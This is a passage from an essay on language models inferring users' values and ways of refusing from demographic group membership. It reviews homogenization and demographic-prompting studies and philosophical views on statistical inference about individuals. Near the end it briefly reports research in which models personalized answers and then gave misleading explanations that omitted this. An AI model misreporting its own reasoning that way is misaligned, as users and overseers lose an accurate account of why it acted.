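Calibration protects users only if the system's beliefs about groups are accurate and leave room for individuals. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether language models meet these conditions when predicting people's values. They had seven models predict how 1,000 respondents to the international World Values Survey answered 55 questions. The models received no information about the person, a profile or a conversation. The profile listed age, education, occupation, continent, socio-economic status and immigration status, but not language or country.

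The researchers measured accuracy by correlating each person's real answers with the model's. They also measured homogenization, the model's tendency to pull its estimates for individuals towards their group's average. They found the middle answer to each question within a group and counted how often the model's answers were closer to it than the person's own. Another randomly chosen group member's answers would be closer about 50% of the time.

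| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Closer to the group, profile | Closer to the group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
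| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles made five models more accurate, and all five exceeded the 50% baseline. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that, for those five models, the pull towards the group was significantly stronger with the real labels on all six attributes. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with a profile but still gave answers close to the group's middle for 69% of people.

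A high homogenization rate isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who knew only people's groups and wanted to minimize the average error would predict each group's middle answers for all its members, and would score about 100%. A model with no information gives everyone the same answers and scores only about 50%, even though this removes all differences between people. It is more worrying that five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which an accurate group prior wouldn't do even without personal data.

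Homogenization fell for all seven models when the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation, from an average of 66% to 44%. But for four models, including GPT-5.1, answers based on the conversations were less accurate than answers based on no information at all. The drop in homogenization therefore doesn't seem to support individual learning, since a model's answers can move away from the group's average without becoming more accurate for the individual.

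Most of these conversations were also synthetic, with GPT-5 playing users who wanted career or investment advice. The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations and four models, and three of the models again moved away from the group averages. But this check measured only the distance from the group, not whether the answers fitted the person better.

In a small experiment, the researchers added statements about a person's values to the profile given to GPT-5.1, as an assistant's memory might. Homogenization rose from 81% to 93%. The cause is unclear because the statements came from the same survey and the original profile stayed in the prompt. Still, the result is a reason to store a user's actual replies rather than a summary such as "prefers harmony", which might act as another group label.

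None of this research measured approval or refusal. People in a group may share a way of saying no while disagreeing about religion or politics, so a group average could be a better guide to their phrasing than to their values.

### Whom a demographic prompt helps

An average gain can also hide losses for particular groups. To examine this, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite workplace emails are. They compared the models' ratings with 43,402 judgments by 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. Each model rated the texts once without a profile and once from the perspective of a particular group.

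Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters, another sign that no default is neutral. Adding a profile had almost no average effect on the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, but it moved them closer to White people and men and further from Black people, Asian people and women.

The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black rater made its ratings 0.074 less similar to those of real Black raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's probability one step in the wrong direction on the five-point rating scale. For Black women, similarity fell by 0.087.

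The next table shows why. The middle column shows how far each group's average rating differed from everyone's average, and the last shows how far the profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real difference | Shift from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, Asian raters | −0.003 | +0.010 |
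| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, women | +0.001 | +0.009 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters on offensiveness and showed a difference for women that didn't exist. On politeness, the task closest to reading an indirect reply, adding profiles didn't make the models less accurate for any minority group. But the models seem to have improved partly by accident. Without profiles, they rated the emails as much less polite than people did, and most profiles raised their ratings. The Asian profile also raised them, although Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average.

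A test that measured only accuracy would count this as a success. If an assistant's main fault were missing refusals, any group label that made it more cautious would improve its score, even if the assistant learned nothing about that group from it. A developer should therefore check whether the change in the assistant's readings matches a difference measured among real speakers. The study covered only English texts and asked people for opinions about other people's words, so it is still unknown how often models invent differences in refusals.

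### Whether an accurate inference can wrong someone

Almost everyone would object to a system that invents differences between groups, but philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to draw inferences that the evidence supports. *Differences that make a difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave work to raise children. She can say "Don't judge me by my group!" even if the statistics are right.

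The philosopher Rima Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, argues that a belief about someone based on their group membership can wrong them even when it fits the evidence. In her main example, a philosopher of colour is returning to a table at a conference dinner when another guest, Jim, asks her where his water is. Few philosophers look like her and many of the waiters do, so Jim has good evidence that she is a waiter. Basu thinks he still owes her an apology for what he believed as well as what he said, because he treated her as an object to classify and predict, and ignored how she sees herself.

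One objection is that beliefs should depend only on evidence. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) describes a "redundancy problem" for views like Basu's. If a belief is morally wrong because it is false or lacks support, the evidence already gives Jim a reason to reject it, and a moral reason adds nothing. If the evidence supports the belief, it's hard to see how a moral duty could bear on whether the belief is true.

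Basu replies that evidence doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. We demand more evidence to convict someone of a crime than to settle a playground dispute. In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), she argues that the amount of evidence required rises with the risk of wronging someone. On this view, Jim needed more than his colleague's skin colour before he concluded that she was a waiter.

An assistant could partly follow this advice by raising the penalty for mistakes that would insult a user. If the penalty for wrongly holding back rose from 4 to 10, the assistant would need to be 90% sure of a refusal, instead of 75%, before it held back. It would then ask the minority in the first example rather than rely on the 80% figure. But this changes only how the assistant acts. Basu thinks even a true belief that nobody reveals can wrong someone, and no penalty for mistakes would prevent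 that.

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Benjamin Eidelson rejects the idea that fairness forbids generalizations. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he argues that people matter as individuals because they can shape their own lives. He thinks respecting someone's individuality means paying attention to the choices through which she shapes her life. This may require a decision-maker to consider more facts, but it never requires excluding true and relevant ones.

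On Eidelson's view, an assistant is wrong to keep applying a group convention after the user has shown that she doesn't follow it. The view allows the assistant to use a group prior if it also gives proper weight to her own replies, and may sometimes require it to do so. Eidelson writes about university admissions, where he thinks an applicant's race can affect what her record shows about her. A language convention can similarly affect what a user's words show about her choice. If she has refused in the way people around her refuse, an assistant that ignores the convention overrides a decision that was hers to make.

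Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, think Eidelson's account doesn't capture what is distinctive about treating someone as an individual. Locking someone up unjustly violates her autonomy, but her complaint wouldn't be that her jailer had ignored her individuality. They propose that respect for individuality means paying attention to people as agents, with their own beliefs and intentions. Judging someone by a social category such as race fails this test if it involves ignoring evidence of her own intentions.

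In their example, a college admissions officer rejects an applicant called Muhammad because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The officer's inference doesn't depend on anything Muhammad has done. An assistant that reads a reply by a group convention is at least trying to work out what the user meant by something she said. If it used her name to guess what she wanted before she had answered, it would be acting much more like the officer.

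The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, offers the strongest defence of statistical inference. He holds that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, "statistical or non-statistical". The officer fails this test because he had Muhammad's CV and barely looked at it. An assistant would also fail if it ignored either a reliable group convention or the user's earlier replies. Since an assistant can usually ask a user what she meant, her answer is often reasonably available too.

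Liu and Liang (2020) discuss a challenge that supports this defence. Someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" may conclude that the two are a couple. That inference works only because couples use the word more than others do, even though it seems to rest on evidence about those two people in particular. Similarly, an assistant reading a new user's words has to rely on a generalization, drawn either from everyone or from a narrower group.

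Eidelson replies, in a passage Munch and Knudsen also quote, that Lippert-Rasmussen treats a particular way of failing another person as a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A careless weather forecaster also neglects available information, but she doesn't insult anyone. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that a careful inference from group membership is wrong, and Eidelson doesn't think such inferences are always wrong.

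### What people mean and what people are like

Assuming that a user says no indirectly seems much less serious than assuming that she is a criminal. Bayes' rule makes this distinction more precise by separating how people phrase their replies from how often they refuse, P(R). An assumption about how often a group's members refuse is closer to a judgment about character, because it concerns what they want rather than how they use language.

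In the first invented community, where people used "I'll think about it" for 30% of refusals and 10% of open answers, the reply was a refusal 75% of the time. Suppose the system also assumes that people in this community refuse 70% of such requests instead of half. The probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 87.5%

The extra 12.5 points come from an assumption about what she wants rather than how she speaks. A system could use group membership to interpret phrasing but apply the same P(R) to everyone. This would make it less accurate if the groups really do refuse at different rates, but it would avoid treating a user as difficult or compliant because of her background. Developers would need to measure how each group phrases refusals separately from how often it refuses. A system can't separate the two if it learns only how often "I'll think about it" turned out to be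 a refusal in each group, like the 80% and 20% in the earlier examples.

Phrasing differs from Jim's mistake in another way. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), Basu points out that an unjust world can supply evidence for objectionable beliefs. Few of the diners at Jim's table looked like his colleague, and that pattern may itself reflect unfairness. Persian speakers' habit of refusing an offer twice before accepting doesn't depend on anyone having treated them unjustly.

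Basu would deny that guesses about a person's phrasing are always harmless, because she thinks even beliefs about trivial matters can wrong people. Her evidence is that people resent Sherlock Holmes for deducing what they had for breakfast, but Holmes announces his deductions. Her examples of unspoken beliefs, a racist stereotype about how someone smells and a suspicion of theft, are not trivial. None of these cases shows that a belief can wrong someone when it is both trivial and private, as most people would describe a silent guess about what a user means by "if you like".

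The guess can still concern something important to the user. Basu thinks it is worse to ignore parts of a person's identity that are central to her, especially if she belongs to a marginalized group and often has to deal with other people's assumptions. The Canadian whose parents came from Iran might not care whether his assistant treats him as indirect, but might care a great deal that it still treats him as a foreigner.

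A prior about phrasing can also be dangerous even if it isn't insulting. If an assistant learns that a group's first "no" is often polite, it may discount a refusal that a member of the group meant. By contrast, reading "if you like" as a possible refusal usually causes only a delay. A developer could therefore use group conventions to make the assistant more cautious, but never to turn an apparent refusal into permission. People who use ritual refusals would miss out on some offers, though the assistant could repeat an offer without acting on it.

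### Letting users see and correct the assumption

Some of these worries would shrink if users could see how the assistant had interpreted their answers and correct it. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a correction is relevant information that the assistant must use. On Eidelson's, it is also the user's choice about how she wants to be read, which deserves attention. An assistant that ignored the correction would be at fault on both views, even if its original guess was reasonable.

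Basu thinks that correcting a mistaken belief about someone doesn't remove the wrong of having formed it. In one of her examples, Mark has been sober for eight months and comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on him. His partner, Maria, concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology even before he explains. But the example depends largely on their relationship, which entitles Mark to expect Maria to think better of him than the evidence suggests. Few people have that kind of relationship with an assistant. Basu also accepts that people sometimes invite others to make predictions about them. A user who hands over her errands has invited some predictions, though it's less clear that she has invited any based on her surname.

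Correcting an assistant also takes effort, which falls on the people whom the group prior fits worst. Users who rarely object will benefit least from being able to correct it. Someone with a misleading name may have to correct every new assistant she uses, while most people never have to. A system can reduce this burden by applying each correction to more than the phrase the user corrected. If she explains that "if you like" means yes, the assistant should also become less sure that she belongs to the group, and so less ready to apply the group's conventions when she says "maybe later".

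The assistant must also decide what to show her. "I kept the draft because people with Japanese names often refuse this way" is honest, but many people would find it offensive. "I took that as a no and kept the draft" lets her fix the mistake without hearing about her name, but she couldn't tell that the assistant keeps making the same mistake because of it. The assistant could give the short message by default and list the cues it used on a settings page, where she could turn them off.

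That list would have to come from the software's own records. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which language models personalized their answers but, when asked about it, produced misleading explanations that left out the personalization. If the group prior is a number the developer set, the software can display it and let the user change it. If it exists only as an association inside the model, turning off a setting may not remove it.
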